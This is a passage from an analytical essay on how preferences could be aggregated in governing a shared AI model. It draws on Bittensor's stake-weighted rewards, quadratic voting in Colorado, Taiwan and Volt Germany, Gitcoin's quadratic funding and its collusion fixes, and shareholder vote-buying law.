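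Bittensor is a network of markets for AI tasks such as running or training models. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The network combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more tokens behind them, and distributes newly created tokens according to the result. In a 2025 analysis of the 64 markets then active, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun found that token holdings and rewards were both highly concentrated, and that rewards depended far more on a participant's tokens than on the quality of their work. They proposed capping the weight of the largest holdings.

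This resembles paying to train a shared model in that money affects which outputs earn a reward. But the validators are supposed to judge quality, and most of the markets have little to do with contested values. If wealth distorts the scores even there, it would probably distort them at least as much where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. Mainstream AI offers no better case. Allen and colleagues report that its developers have yet to adopt decentralised governance in any real way.

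Dissatisfied blockchain users can also copy the system and continue under their own rules, as the Steem users did. Ethereum split in 2016 over whether to reverse a large theft, and both versions survived. Users of a shared model can do this only if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and if they can afford to run the copy. Customers of a closed model would have to start again with another provider.

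### Quadratic votes and quadratic funding

The best-known political use of quadratic voting was in April 2019, when the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to choose priorities from 107 bills. Each of the 41 members received 100 tokens, and casting n votes for a bill took n² tokens. A bill on equal pay for equal work came first with 60 votes, or about 1.5 per member.

No member spent everything on one bill, and the ballot separated the clear favourites from the rest. But this was an easy case, because the voters knew one another, belonged to one party, and couldn't vote twice. It also helped that the ballot only ranked the bills. Each bill still had to pass by ordinary majority votes, and a member whose favourite did badly could keep arguing for it.

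Taiwan has used quadratic voting in its presidential hackathon, a competition for public-service projects. Each judge had 99 points, one fewer than it takes to cast ten votes for the same project. After casting nine votes for a favourite, a judge had 18 points left, enough for four votes for a second project and one for each of two others. The organisers adopted the system partly because judges in previous years had tended to follow one another. They considered it a success, but the competition had no comparison group to show whether quadratic voting picked better projects.

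At a party congress in Leipzig, members of Volt Germany used credits to rank topics for their manifesto. On education, most people cast two or three votes, but a minority cast between five and seven, using 25 to 49 credits each. A show of hands would have hidden that difference. A similar ballot could show a provider how strongly its hospital customers feel about a model's behaviour. However, none of the three cases involved money or showed how people respond when they lose something important.

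Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, uses real money. Donors give to projects they like, and Gitcoin divides a pool of matching funds from sponsors using a version of the quadratic funding formula. By 2022 it had distributed more than $60 million to over 3,000 projects.

Real money gives people a reason to cheat, for instance by donating under several names. Gitcoin's main defence has been a digital passport, to which donors add evidence that they are real and distinct people, such as established online accounts. This makes each extra identity harder to create, but honest newcomers may have little evidence to offer, and some people dislike handing it over.

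A passport can't stop real people from colluding, so Gitcoin has also changed the formula. Under the full formula, four people who give $1 each attract $12 in matching funds, or $2 for each of the six possible pairs of donors. One fix reduces the match for any pair who keep giving to the same projects. In a version proposed by Vitalik Buterin, the designer picks a number M and multiplies the pair's match by

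M / (M + the pair's overlap across all projects)

Each time two people both give $1 to the same project, their overlap grows by 1. Suppose M is 5. If the four donors support one project together, the multiplier is 5/6 and the match falls from $12 to $10. If they support five, the multiplier is 1/2 and the total match falls from $60 to $30. The total match can't exceed $60, however many projects they support.

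A later method looks at groups of donors and gives less weight to support from people who have a lot in common. Both methods treat colluding donors and a close community alike, so four neighbours who honestly like the same five projects lose as much as four people running a scam. The same problem would arise in a vote on a shared model, where members of one religion or profession may agree for good reasons.

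Gitcoin's sponsors and donors have used a quadratic rule for years and kept repairing it. But its projects seldom conflict, and donors can ignore software they dislike, whereas users who dislike a shared assistant's caution can't choose a franker version of it. The sums Gitcoin has distributed also don't show that the money went to the projects people valued most.

### Company shares and the limits on selling votes

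Companies have the longest experience with buying votes. Anyone can buy a share and the vote that comes with it, and few people object when large owners outvote small ones. Steven Cox and Dianne Roden studied 98 American companies with two classes of shares between 1984 and 1999, and found that the class with more votes cost 7.7% more on average. The premium depended partly on whether someone was trying to take over the company, which is when votes matter most. This suggests that buyers value votes for the control they give, and pay more when that control is more useful.

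Selling the vote without the share is more controversial. New York law generally forbids shareholders to sell their votes for money, but Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, is more permissive. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a Delaware court held that vote-buying isn't automatically illegal, but is illegal if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders. In a 2002 dispute over the merger of Hewlett-Packard and Compaq, the same court said that shareholders could sell their votes to the highest bidder, but that managers generally may not use the company's own money to buy votes in such a closely fought contest. A marketplace called Shareholder Vote Exchange now auctions the votes that shareholders offer for a particular meeting.

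Vote buying is a legal concern because shareholders normally have a financial reason to vote for what benefits the company. Someone who holds the vote without the financial risk may want the opposite. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry owned a large stake in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Perry bought nearly 10% of Mylan's shares and used other contracts to protect itself if their price fell. It could then vote for Mylan to overpay for King, and profit from its King stake. The companies called off the deal before any vote. In 2009, without admitting wrongdoing, Perry paid $150,000 to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission complaint that it had failed to disclose its Mylan stake. The settlement did not resolve whether buying votes in this way was itself unlawful.

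Shares are a better precedent for a firm's internal assistant than for a public one. Shareholders mostly want the same thing, a higher return, and those who disagree with a decision can sell. Users of a public assistant want different things from it and have nothing to sell when they leave.

Something like Perry's strategy would still be possible if parties could pay to influence a shared model. A hospital chain with its own private assistant might pay to make the shared one less useful to its competitors. Under VCG, the chain would at least have to pay for what the other hospitals lost, which it wouldn't if it bought shares or votes, but it still wouldn't pay for the harm to those hospitals' patients.
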